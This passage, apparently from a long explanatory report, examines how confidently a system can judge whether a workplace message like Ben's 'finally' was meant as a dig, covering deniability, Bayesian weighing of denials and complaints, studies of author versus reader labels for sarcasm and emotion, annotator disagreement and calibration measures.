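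Peet compares the officer's position to a puzzle about evidence. Suppose 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only ten of them bought tickets. Any one spectator is 99% likely to have sneaked in, but most people feel that a court shouldn't convict him on that basis, because he could easily be one of the ten. Similarly, the officer can't rule out that this driver is one of the few people naive enough to think he can pay a fine at the roadside. She has good reason to be very confident, but she doesn't know what he meant. Peet assumes that blaming someone fairly requires knowledge, or at least something more than a high probability. People can still reasonably act on probabilities in other ways, such as by not letting a neighbor babysit if there is strong statistical evidence that he is a serial killer.

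Peet's driver is safe because the officer lacks knowledge. Berstler, in *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, argues that speakers can be safe even when everyone knows exactly what they meant. At a faculty meeting, Lucy glares at her old rival Michael and says she knows that nobody would ever dream of violating the confidentiality of the proceedings. Everyone understands that she is accusing him of doing so. But in many workplaces, an unwritten rule lets people be hostile through hints as long as the official conversation stays polite, and forbids anyone to mention the hints in that conversation. If Michael says the accusation hurt him, he is the one who breaks the rule.

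Open secrets can protect a speaker in a similar way. In another of Berstler's examples, a whole office knows that Mark and Coraline are having an affair, but nobody is allowed to acknowledge it. When Mark asks at a meeting how to improve rapport, Alejandro mutters that the office needs fewer "extracurricular activities". Mark can't object without showing that he understood the joke, and he could only have understood it by assuming that everyone knows about the affair.

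The philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou hold that deniability always depends on what the audience is entitled to conclude. If confronting a speaker would merely be unwise, they say the speaker is "untouchable" but doesn't have deniability. Berstler agrees that fear of reprisals isn't deniability, but replies that these social rules protect Lucy because of how she phrased her remark, and that she would have lost the protection by accusing Michael outright. Berstler's argument relies on constructed examples and hypotheses about social rules, so it doesn't show how common such protection is.

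If Berstler is right, what people do after a disputed message can be misleading evidence about how they read it. Suppose nobody in the team chat objects to Ben's "finally", and Ana answers his explanation with "No worries!" We would expect this if everyone had taken the message as friendly, but also if everyone had seen the dig and was being professional about it.

### How far a denial should move the estimate

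Bayes' rule shows what the value of Ben's denial depends on. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a system starts with a probability of 0.5 that Ben meant a dig. Call speakers "guilty" if they meant one and "innocent" if they didn't. If 95% of innocent speakers would deny it when asked, and so would 80% of guilty ones, then

p(dig | denial) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46.

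The denial barely moves the estimate, because guilty speakers deny almost as often as innocent ones. If only 40% of guilty speakers would deny it, the same calculation would give an estimate of 0.30.

| Guilty speakers who would deny it | Probability of a dig if Ben denies it | Probability of a dig if he is asked and doesn't deny it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.92 |

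The last column shows that a missing denial can be much stronger evidence than a denial. In the second row, a denial lowers the estimate by four points, while its absence raises it by thirty. This applies only if someone has asked Ben the question and he has had a fair chance to answer, because people also leave messages unanswered for unrelated reasons, such as travelling.

The share of guilty speakers who deny an insult probably depends on what would happen if they admitted it. Among friends, someone who made a dig may readily admit it. If an employer disciplines people for deliberate insults, nearly everyone will deny making one, and denials will be almost useless as evidence. So a system can't learn how much to trust denials in one setting and apply the same figure in another.

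The content of the denial can matter more than the fact that Ben made one. Suppose 60% of innocent speakers in his position would deny the dig and produce emails showing that the supplier was late, but only 15% of guilty ones could do the same. The estimated probability that Ben meant a dig then falls from 0.5 to 0.2. It shouldn't fall to zero, because Ben may have been having a dig at Ana even if the supplier was late.

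A denial also won't necessarily bring two people closer to agreement. Before Ben's denial, the outsider put the probability of a dig at 25% and Ana put it at 75%. If both believe that 80% of guilty speakers and 95% of innocent ones would deny it, hearing him deny it moves them to about 22% and 72%. They still disagree about as much as before, even though they treated this evidence in the same way.

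### What the accuser's word is worth

The same reasoning applies to Ana's complaint. Suppose she would object to 60% of real digs and 20% of innocent messages worded like this one. Her complaint then raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.75. If she would object to half of the innocent ones, it raises the estimate only to 0.55.

We can doubt her accuracy without doubting her sincerity. Her history with Ben can make her judgment of him more or less reliable. Two bad meetings may have made her quick to see contempt, or may have taught her how he sounds when he is contemptuous. If complaining would lose her something, such as the goodwill of a manager who likes Ben, she is less likely to do it without good reason, so her complaint should count for more.

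A system can easily count Ana's complaint twice. If the starting figure of 0.5 came from messages that somebody had complained about, it already takes a complaint into account. If Ana is relying on the same words the system has read, her opinion adds less than it seems to. But she can add information the system lacks, such as what Ben said to her in those meetings.

With the more favorable figures for Ana and the 80% figure for Ben, the estimate is 0.75 after her complaint and 0.72 once his denial is included. But multiplying the evidence like this assumes that, given what Ben intended, her complaint has no bearing on whether he would deny it. That may be false, because an angry public accusation could scare a guilty Ben into denying something he would have admitted in private.

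### From intent to blame

The figure of 0.46 is an estimate of what Ben intended, and it doesn't measure how much anyone should blame him. Even if he meant no dig, he may have been careless to write "finally" in front of the whole team. Even a true denial of intent doesn't answer the charge of carelessness, which may be one reason people in the first experiment could blame a speaker as much after a denial as before it. If Peet is right about blame, even a very high probability that Ben meant the dig might not be enough to accuse him of it.

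Hall and Mazzarella note that an implausible denial may further damage the speaker's reputation. If Ben did mean the dig, his denial also gives Ana a new grievance, because he has lied to her. But a system shouldn't count the denial itself against him. In the invented figures above, innocent speakers deny more often than guilty ones, so a penalty for denying would fall mostly on people who had done nothing wrong.

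## How well can outsiders tell what a speaker intended?

Ben has a reason to deny the dig whether or not he meant one. People surveyed about what they meant in their own old posts have much less at stake. Researchers can therefore use their answers as author labels and see how often other readers agree. Most datasets of emotion or sarcasm don't allow this comparison because their labels come from annotators who didn't write the texts.

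### Facts and opinions on Facebook

Chang, Cheng and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood*, surveyed people who had commented on public Facebook Pages in May and June 2019. They focused on exchanges in which one person commented, a second replied, and the first then responded. They asked 9,174 people who had started such an exchange what they had been trying to do, and 7,129 people who had replied in one what they thought the other person was trying to do. Both groups rated, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "definitely", five possible goals: sharing an opinion, seeking opinions, sharing a fact, seeking information and joking.

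Repliers saw more opinions than writers intended. On average, repliers rated the goal of sharing an opinion at 3.8, and writers rated it at 3.4. Repliers also overestimated how often writers were seeking information (2.7 against 2.4) or opinions (2.8 against 2.4), but didn't overestimate fact sharing. Writers who meant to state a fact were slightly more likely to use phrases such as "in fact", but these phrases had no detectable effect on whether repliers saw a fact. Repliers chose the middle of the scale more often than writers did, which suggests they knew they were partly guessing.

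Chang and colleagues got too few responses to compare both sides of the same conversation, so their two surveys cover different conversations. The gap of 0.4 is a difference between two averages, so we can't work out from it how many comments people misread. If some repliers saw opinions that weren't there and an equal number missed real ones, the averages would match even though many repliers had misread the comments. The surveys also asked about facts and opinions, so they don't show how well people recognize hostility. Jokes would have been closer to Ben's case, but they made up only about 10% of comments in each survey, and Chang and colleagues left them out of most of the analysis.

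They also tested whether repliers' labels can replace writers' labels in training a classifier. They trained one copy of BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by today's standards, on about 5,000 comments labeled by their writers, and another copy on repliers' labels. They tested both on 1,000 more comments whose writers had stated their intentions. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random comment written with a given goal than to a random comment written without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. Using repliers' labels lowered AUC by 3.4% on average. For seeking opinions, for example, it fell from 0.72 to 0.68.

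This loss is modest. Even the classifiers trained on writers' labels scored only 0.68 to 0.83, so inferring intentions was hard whichever labels they were trained on. A current model would probably do better, but if it were trained on repliers' labels, it could still learn their tendency to see opinions.

Conversations also tended to be less civil after a comment meant as a fact looked like an opinion. Chang and colleagues took comments that their writers had meant as facts and used a classifier to estimate how much each would look like an opinion to a replier. Their measure of incivility was the highest score that Facebook's hate speech classifier gave any comment in the rest of the thread. When a comment looked one standard deviation more like an opinion, later incivility was 0.30 standard deviations higher, after controlling for incivility in the first two comments and for the writer's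 and replier's age and gender. They also had six people label 330 comments. The median incivility score was 0.09 in threads whose first comment looked like an opinion to these annotators and 0.07 in threads where it looked like a fact.

The second difference is small, and neither result shows that misreading caused the incivility. A factual claim about a divisive subject may look like an opinion and also attract abuse.

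### Emotions in social media posts

Li and colleagues collected authors' and outsiders' labels for the same texts, which the Facebook surveys lacked. The 729 posts came from 123 social media users in the United States, who marked every emotion they thought each post expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people labeled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the author on at least two of these. Five language models also labeled the posts.

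Li and colleagues scored the outsiders by F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Suppose authors marked ten posts as expressing pride, and an annotator marked eight, four of which were among the authors' ten. The annotator's precision is 4/8, the share of the annotator's choices that were right. The annotator's recall is 4/10, the share of the authors' choices that the annotator found. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

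which is 0.44 in this example. A perfect annotator would score 1. Averaged over all the emotions, annotators who shared the author's demographics scored 0.32, the other annotators scored 0.28, and a majority vote of the five models scored 0.40.

The models' advantage came from recall. They found 50% of the emotions that authors had marked, compared with 29% for annotators who shared the authors' demographics. Precision was 0.38 for both, so when a model labeled a post with an emotion, the author agreed only about 38% of the time. The models did better partly by naming more emotions. They labeled 0.1% of posts as neutral, while authors labeled 6.3% that way.

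Some of these errors are mix-ups between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement. To check how many, Li and colleagues merged the options into seven broad groups. Scores rose to 0.47 and 0.45 for the two sets of people and 0.54 for the models, so outsiders still often got the general kind of emotion wrong.

Outsiders did very well when authors named their feelings, for example by writing "happy" or "thank you". They did badly when the wording contained few clues, as in a post that introduced a pet dove called Toki with a smiley, which its author marked as expressing love, excitement and optimism. Outsiders also struggled with comments from Reddit discussions, probably because they couldn't see what the author was replying to.

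The models, all from 2023 and 2024, were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Today's models are much stronger, so we shouldn't treat 0.40 as the limit for models. A better model may detect cues that these missed, but it can't identify a feeling that the post shows no sign of.

The models also agreed with one another more than people did. For the average emotion, all five models gave the same answer on 84% of posts, while all the human annotators did so on 70%. Some of the difference arises because five raters are more likely to be unanimous than six. But the models' agreement clearly didn't mean their answers were close to the authors' own. A system that polls several models and treats their agreement as confidence could therefore be badly overconfident.

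### Sarcasm

Sarcasm is closer to what Ana suspects in Ben's message. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024) introduced the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, in which speakers and observers rated the same replies for sarcasm. The 188 speakers imagined conversations with a friend or colleague called Steve and typed what they would say to him. In one situation, Steve gives them a watering can for their birthday although they don't own any plants. One participant answered, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." The speakers rated how sarcastic they had been, from 1 to 6, only after finishing all the situations. Between four and six observers then rated each of the 7,040 replies.

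Speakers rated 31% of their own replies as at least "somewhat" sarcastic, and observers rated 34% of them that way. These similar averages could hide many disagreements about individual replies, as they could on Facebook. *Intended and Perceived Sarcasm Between Close Friends* (Jang, Braun and Frassinelli, 2023) cites earlier research that counted such disagreements about tweets. Outside annotators missed 30% of the tweets that were meant sarcastically, and 45% of the tweets they considered sarcastic were sincere, according to the people who wrote them.

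In their own experiments with the first part of the corpus, Jang and colleagues also asked about the purpose of each reply. When observers thought a speaker was gently criticizing Steve, they tended to rate the reply as more sarcastic, but speakers who said they were gently criticizing him didn't rate their own replies as significantly more sarcastic. If this holds outside the experiments, a reader who correctly senses a mild complaint in "finally" may wrongly conclude that the thanks were sarcastic too.

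Jang and Frassinelli trained three small classifiers on the corpus. The classifiers scored 0.69 to 0.73 when trained and tested on the observers' labels, but 0.65 to 0.68 on the speakers' labels. This may be because classifiers, like observers, have to rely on what is visible, or because the observers' label combines several people's ratings and so is less erratic than one speaker's. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent competition that used the same corpus but had systems predict the observers' ratings. Its results therefore don't show whether newer models are better at recognizing what speakers intended.

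*Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* (Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) tested how well readers detect sarcasm. Five native speakers judged each of 1,400 English texts, 200 of which were sarcastic according to their authors. Individual readers had an F1 of 0.523. The majority vote of the five scored 0.613, slightly better than the 0.605 of the best model in a competition held that year.

The majority recognized 161 of the 200 sarcastic texts, but it also labeled 164 sincere texts as sarcastic. So only about half of the 325 texts it labeled sarcastic were meant that way. One sincere post that both the readers and the model mistook for sarcasm was "Well this is awesome news to wake up to!" Like Ben's message, it is enthusiastic and gives no hint of what it is about.

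Missing context also led readers to overlook sarcasm. Abu Farha and colleagues attributed 69% of these errors to a lack of information about the speaker or the world. For example, a reader who doesn't know what the weather was like can't tell whether someone who says they're glad it lasted all weekend means it.

People did much better when Abu Farha and colleagues showed them a sarcastic text next to a sincere version by the same author and asked which was sarcastic. The majority chose correctly for 97% of the pairs. This task is easier partly because readers know that one text must be sarcastic. They can also often learn the author's real opinion from the sincere version, while a reader of a single message has to guess it.

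### What senders and recipients expect

Writers often overestimate how well their tone comes across. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment with 12 university students in which senders emailed sarcastic and serious statements. The senders predicted that recipients would identify the tone correctly 97% of the time, but the actual rate was 84%. In another experiment, senders predicted nearly 80% and recipients managed just over 50%, little better than guessing between two tones. Those recipients believed they had been right about 90% of the time.

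Kruger and colleagues think that senders "hear" their own intended tone as they write and forget that recipients can't. One of their examples is a remark about a film, "Blues Brothers, 2000—now that's a sequel." It is obviously sarcastic when spoken with an eye roll and the stress on "that's", but in writing it could be praise. In another test, described by the British Psychological Society, participants read a sarcastic message aloud in a neutral tone before sending it, and their predictions became more accurate.

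The first experiment was tiny, and Kruger and colleagues warn that 84% is quite high, so it doesn't show that people are bad at conveying sarcasm by email. The gap between confidence and accuracy matters more for disputes like Ana and Ben's. Ben may be sure everyone could see he was relieved, and Ana equally sure she saw a dig. Both can be sincere, so a system shouldn't treat how certain they sound as strong evidence of what the message meant.

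### Can authors be wrong about their own intentions?

So far, a reader who disagrees with the author has counted as wrong. But authors may misremember what they meant, describe it too kindly, or never have settled on one meaning. If so, some apparent misreadings are errors in the author labels.

Memory doesn't seem to be the main problem. On Facebook, the time between writing a comment and answering the survey had almost no correlation with people's answers (at most 0.02). Individual errors could have cancelled out, though, so this shows only that answers didn't drift in a consistent direction. Hindsight is harder to rule out, because the survey showed writers the reply they had received, and someone whose comment had started an argument might prefer to remember it as a plain statement of fact.

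Li and colleagues looked for author labels that the post couldn't reasonably justify. Two of the researchers checked each post separately, and a third settled disagreements. They flagged 9.2% of the labels but kept them in the data, because a label that looks odd to an outsider may still describe what the author felt. Abu Farha and colleagues also suspected errors in some authors' labels. In one example, the author wrote about losing a follower after mentioning being unwell, added "Dontcha love Twitter," and labeled the post as not sarcastic.

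Speakers may also use the same label differently. Jang and colleagues found that people who used more sarcasm in everyday life rated their own replies as slightly less sarcastic. The researchers suggest that these people have a higher threshold for calling something sarcastic. Two speakers could then have the same intention and label it differently.

How much these errors matter depends on which texts they affect. As a rough calculation, suppose that 126 of the 1,400 author labels in the sarcasm study (9%) were wrong. If the errors were spread at random, readers who found a text sarcastic would still be right about half the time. If all the errors were among the texts that readers found sarcastic and authors called sincere, the readers would be right 88% of the time. Li and colleagues found most of the doubtful labels on posts where outsiders and authors disagreed. But outsiders decided which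 labels were doubtful, so we would expect this pattern even if the authors were right.

Kruger and colleagues' experiments largely avoid the problem because the senders set out to write some sarcastic and some serious statements, so they didn't have to reconstruct their intentions later. Recipients still misread the statements, so faulty author labels can't explain all the errors, though they may explain some. Faulty labels are also a reason to be wary of very high accuracy figures, since no one can show that a system is right 99% of the time by testing it against labels that are wrong 5% of the time.

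### How confident can a system be from the text alone?

The counts that Abu Farha and colleagues published allow a direct check. The table divides the 1,400 texts according to whether they were classified as sarcastic by the majority of readers, the best model, both or neither.

| Who found the text sarcastic | Number of texts | Share that authors had labeled sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers and model | 167 | 71% |
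| Readers only | 158 | 27% |
| Model only | 56 | 16% |
| Neither | 1,019 | 3% |

Even when most readers and the best model agreed that a text was sarcastic, the author disagreed more than a quarter of the time. A system that assigned 90% confidence to sarcasm in those 167 texts would have been overconfident. The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because a system could have been right 86% of the time on this dataset by labeling every text as not sarcastic.

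The 71% ceiling depends on how common sarcasm is. Readers and the model both called 59.5% of the sarcastic texts sarcastic, and 4% of the sincere ones, so they were about 15 times as likely to agree that a text was sarcastic when the author meant it that way. If those rates stayed the same, the probability that the author of such a text meant to be sarcastic would be 44% in a setting where one message in twenty is sarcastic and 94% where half are. For the outsider who started with a 10% chance that Ben meant a dig, it would be 62%. A system therefore can't justify a particular number from the text alone, and also needs to know how often people in that setting say such things.

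Disputed messages are probably harder to interpret than the ones in these studies. People seldom argue about what a message meant when its meaning is obvious, so a system that is right 84% of the time on ordinary emails could do much worse on the few that lead to a complaint. It would need to be tested separately on disputed messages before anyone could claim the same accuracy for them.

A system can be highly confident about some messages. Outsiders made few mistakes about posts whose authors named the emotion, and a message that calls Ana lazy and useless needs little interpretation. But when a friendly reading is still plausible, these studies give a system little reason to be more than about 70% confident from the text alone, unless it has been more accurate than that on similar messages whose authors explained what they meant. Better models may raise this limit, but for a message as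 short as Ben's, seeing the rest of the thread will probably help more.

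## What does disagreement among annotators say about the right level of confidence?

Without author labels, people who build and test AI systems have only annotators' opinions. Suppose ten people read Ben's message and six see a dig at Ana. For a long time, the standard practice was to record "dig" as the correct answer and discard the other four votes. Anyone who later trained or tested a system on that label could not tell that readers had been split.

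### From noise to information

Discarding the minority's answers makes sense if the minority made mistakes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this with natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. One example is judging whether "Tony bent the rod" implies that Tony caused the bending. They took 500 pairs of sentences from five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 people, who moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

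If disagreement is only noise, the ratings for a pair of sentences should scatter around one true value and form a single bell curve. If people interpret the sentences differently, the ratings may form two humps. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten ratings aside and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings. A hump that appeared by chance in the fitted ratings would be unlikely to reappear in the ones set aside.

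Most pairs had one consensus value, but about 20% had a substantial second group of raters, and accounting for these extra groups generally helped predict the new ratings. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. The share is probably higher for disputed utterances than in these datasets.

Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* for plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. A single correct label works for whether a picture contains a bird, but less well for whether a comment is toxic, or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no in reply to "Everything ok?" Plank wants researchers to publish every annotator's label and to test models against the full distribution of labels as well as the most common one.

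Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views can't all be right. Whether competing views of a disputed utterance can all be right depends on the question. The six readers and the four can both be right about how Ben's message comes across, but one group is usually wrong about whether he meant a dig.

### Why annotators disagree

A six-to-four split can have several causes. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of this research, trace disagreement to the text, the annotators and the task, and separate systematic causes from random ones. In Ben's case, the main possibilities are these:

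| Cause | What may have happened | What might change the split |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear text | "Finally" fits both a slow colleague and a slow supplier | Clearer wording, which only Ben could have supplied |
| Missing context | Nobody showed the readers the supplier's emails | Showing them the emails |
| Differing readers | Some readers work in offices where such remarks are usually digs | Choosing different readers |
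| Vague instructions | Some readers judged Ben's intention and others judged how the message sounds | Asking a more precise question |
| Carelessness | Someone clicked the wrong answer | Asking again, or removing careless readers |

Annotators may disagree more when they have more context. In a second experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people to judge pairs of single words, then the same words in sentences, then the sentences with a full paragraph of context. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. The researchers suggest that people fall back on a standard interpretation when they see only a word, while a paragraph gives them more to interpret. Fatigue from reading long passages could also make ratings more erratic. But fatigue shouldn't sort people into two groups, and the researchers' measure of such grouping also rose from words to sentences, though not from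 sentences to paragraphs.

Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, found something similar with pictures. Five people judged whether a statement followed from a photo's caption, and later judged the same statement against the photo. Across 225 statements, disagreement fell for 63 and rose for 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. The supplier's emails might likewise settle the question for some readers but make others wonder why Ben thanked Ana in front of the whole team. More context could still make readers more accurate about what Ben meant, even if they disagree as much as before. Neither study could test this, because neither had an author to ask what was meant.

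Differences between readers can be systematic. According to Xu and Jurgens, political and racial attitudes correlate with people's judgments of toxicity, and members of a community label gang-related language differently from academics. But in less socially charged tasks, demographic groups often explain little of the disagreement, so a system can't reliably use a person's age or gender to infer how they will read a message.

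Vague instructions are easier to fix. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently labeled political texts using brief instructions. They scored only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is agreement at chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.64 after they wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The question "Is this message a dig?" is just as vague, because it doesn't specify whether readers should judge Ben's intention or the impression he gave.

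Carelessness also causes some disagreement, but it probably can't explain a split as even as six to four. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time when they saw the same item again. If the questions were yes-or-no and every inconsistency came from a random slip, each answer would have about a 15% chance of being a slip. Ten readers who all saw a dig would then cast six or fewer votes for "dig" only about one time in twenty.

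Individual readers can also be confident when they disagree with each other. Riedler and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. The average was 5.4 when all five raters agreed about a caption and 4.7 when they split three to two. So "60% dig" could describe ten people who each find the message hard to interpret, or six who are sure it is a dig and four who are sure it isn't. A system that outputs only "60%" doesn't distinguish these cases, although the second is much more likely to start a quarrel.

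### Two measures of confidence

To see how a split should affect a system's confidence, we need a way to score confidence. The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts a system's judgments into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of judgments that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

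where n_b is the number of judgments in bin b and N is the total. If a system is 90% confident in all of its judgments and right about 80% of them, its ECE is 0.10.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probability a system gave and what turned out to be true:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²,

where p_i is the probability of a dig in message i, and y_i is 1 if it was a dig and 0 if it wasn't. Lower is better. A perfect system scores 0, and one that is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The calibrated but useless system that always answers 50% has an ECE of 0 when half the messages are digs, but a Brier score of 0.25.

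Both measures require a right answer, and researchers have often used the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this is misleading when readers are split. They imagine an ideal model that always predicts the exact share of readers who choose each label. Its top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%. But its confidence is below 100% whenever readers disagree, so it is underconfident as measured by ECE. To get a better score, it would have to predict less disagreement than there is.

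Ben's message shows the problem in miniature. Suppose one model gives a 0.95 probability of a dig and another gives 0.6, which matches the six readers in ten. If we treat "dig" as the right answer because it won the vote, the Brier scores are (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and the first model looks far better. If we instead pick one of the ten readers at random and use that person's answer, the expected scores are

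- 0.6 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.95 − 0)² ≈ 0.36 for the first model
- 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24 for the second.

A model gets its best expected score by giving a probability of 0.6, the share of readers who see a dig. If the model's probability is p and the share is s, the expected score is (p − s)² + s(1 − s), where lower is better. Matching the share reduces the first term to zero. The second term, here 0.24, comes from the readers' disagreement, and no model can remove it.

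The same is true of ECE. Suppose that for each of 100 messages, six in ten readers choose the label "dig". The majority label is then "dig" every time. Measured against these labels, a model that always gives "dig" a probability of 0.6 has an ECE of 0.40, and one that always gives it 0.95 has an ECE of 0.05. If each label instead comes from one randomly chosen reader, about 60 of the 100 labels will be "dig". The first model's ECE is then close to 0, and the second's is about 0.35.

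Baan and colleagues confirmed the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset that collected 100 new votes on each of a set of sentence pairs that had divided earlier annotators. They compared the ideal model with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that they had trained for the task. The ideal model had an ECE of 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14, although RoBERTa disagreed with the majority on about a quarter of the pairs. They then applied temperature scaling, a standard fix that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor. RoBERTa's ECE fell to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the annotators' votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, which means that on average 22 percentage points of probability were still on the wrong labels.

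They propose this distance as a measure of calibration, along with two others. One compares how evenly the model and the readers spread their answers, and the other checks whether both rank the labels in the same order. These measures can be calculated for a single message, while ECE can only be calculated for a whole set.

Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, repairs ECE in a similar way, replacing the share of right answers in each bin with the average of the labels' probabilities. Leznik also argues that ordinary ECE favors overconfident models even when the right answer is a random draw, such as one reader's vote. That seems mistaken, because ECE compares averages over many cases, so the random draws largely cancel out, as in the example of the 100 messages. The harm comes from turning a 60% share into a 100% label.

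The majority label is sometimes the right target. If a panel of moderators decides cases by majority vote, a system might be asked how likely the panel is to call Ben's message a dig. An answer of 95% could be correct even if the system expects only 60% to 70% of people to read it as a dig. But that 95% is not the chance that any one reader will take the message that way.

Measuring the share of people who favor an interpretation takes more annotators than most projects hire. With six votes out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the share in the wider population runs from about 31% to 83%. With 60 out of 100, it runs from about 50% to 69%. If a population is evenly divided between two interpretations, three annotators picked at random will all agree one time in four, so a unanimous label from three people is weak grounds for high confidence.

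### A competition to predict disagreement

Researchers have tried to build systems that predict disagreement directly. In LeWiDi-2025 (short for "Learning With Disagreements"), the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues organized, 15 teams worked on four datasets:

- the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, with about 7,000 replies that observers had rated from 1 to 6
- nearly 19,000 replies from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, which people had labeled as ironic or not
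- 500 pairs of questions, which four people had rated for how close they were to paraphrases
- 500 sentence pairs for natural language inference, which the same number of people had labeled.

The organizers scored the systems on two tasks. In the first, a system predicted the share of annotators who would choose each label, and its score was the distance between the predicted and actual shares. For ratings on a scale, this distance grew with the size of the error, so a system that predicted 5 when everyone answered 6 scored better than one that predicted 1. In the second task, a system predicted what each annotator would answer. The first task is closer to predicting how readers in general take Ben's message, and the second to predicting how Ana takes it.

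The best systems clearly beat a baseline that always gave the most common answer, but they still made large errors. On irony, the overall winner's predicted shares were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Predicting individual annotators was harder still. The winner got 28.9% of their irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. Systems did better on sarcasm, where the winner's average error for individual annotators was about 16% of the length of the scale, compared with 24% for the baseline.

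The three best teams in the first task estimated the shares by predicting each annotator's label and adding up the results. The winners found that examples of a person's earlier labels helped a lot, while demographic information made almost no difference. This suggests a private adviser could learn something about Ana from how she has read other messages. But every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show how well these systems would predict a stranger's labels.

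### Are models unsure about the same texts as people?

A general-purpose model would need no extra training if its uncertainty already matched people's disagreement. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested this with four small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They asked each model 40 times which emotions a Reddit comment expressed, and compared the spread of its answers with the spread of the human labels. Over 2,000 comments, the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24, where 1 would mean that the model and the people ranked the comments by uncertainty in the same order. A much smaller model, a version of RoBERTa trained on the same dataset, reached 0.47.

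The models came closest to people on emotions that writers tend to name, such as gratitude. They did badly on approval and realization, which readers usually have to infer from the writer's attitude. Three of the four models also chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did, so a system built on one of them might too often read Ben's message as a dig. Adjusting the models' probabilities afterwards closed at most 14% of the gap with the human labels. Larger models, or models given some examples first, might do better, but Inoshita and colleagues tested neither.

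Riedler and colleagues found weak correlations between people's uncertainty and that of 13 fairly small models that can process images. The median correlation was 0.235 for captions and 0.147 for photos.

Nakamura and colleagues got more encouraging results with a different method and a wider range of models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Thirteen models and the three researchers labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, a model matched one researcher's label 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they didn't. Some of that drop is inevitable, because matching a researcher's label is harder on texts that people disagree about.

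Disagreement among the models is better evidence. Two models picked at random would disagree about 7.5% of the time when the three researchers were unanimous, and 25% of the time when the researchers were split. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models were likewise less certain about questions on which three human annotators agreed less. But *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), which used content moderation data, found that models' uncertainty only partly matched people's, more closely in some datasets than in others.

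These results are compatible. Nakamura and colleagues compared group averages, which can differ a lot even when uncertainty is a poor guide to any single text. They also measured disagreement between models, while the two studies with weak correlations measured each model's own uncertainty. With only three to five people per text, the measure of human disagreement is also noisy, which lowers any correlation. Disagreement among several good models seems useful for finding messages that are likely to divide people, for instance when choosing which cases to escalate, but one model's uncertainty about a message is a poor substitute for asking readers.

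### Six readers in ten isn't a 60% chance of intent

Even if we could predict exactly how readers would split, we still wouldn't know how likely Ben was to have meant a dig. In *iSarcasm*, when at least two of three outside readers (67%) saw sarcasm in a tweet, the writer had meant it sarcastically only 55% of the time.

The gap can go in either direction, because the chance that a tweet was meant sarcastically also depends on how common sarcasm is. With the same votes and the same reader error rates, the 55% would fall to about 22% where one message in twenty is sarcastic and rise to 84% where half are.

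Counting votes from more readers can also produce too much confidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that each reader recognizes 65% of real digs and mistakes 35% of innocent messages for digs. If the readers' errors were independent, six votes out of ten would raise the probability that Ben intended a dig from 50% to about 78%. Sixty votes out of 100 would make it practically certain, although the share is the same. That certainty would be unjustified if none of the 100 readers knew about the supplier, because they could all be making the same mistake for the same reason. Adding readers makes the estimate of the share more precise, but it doesn't provide the information in the missing emails.

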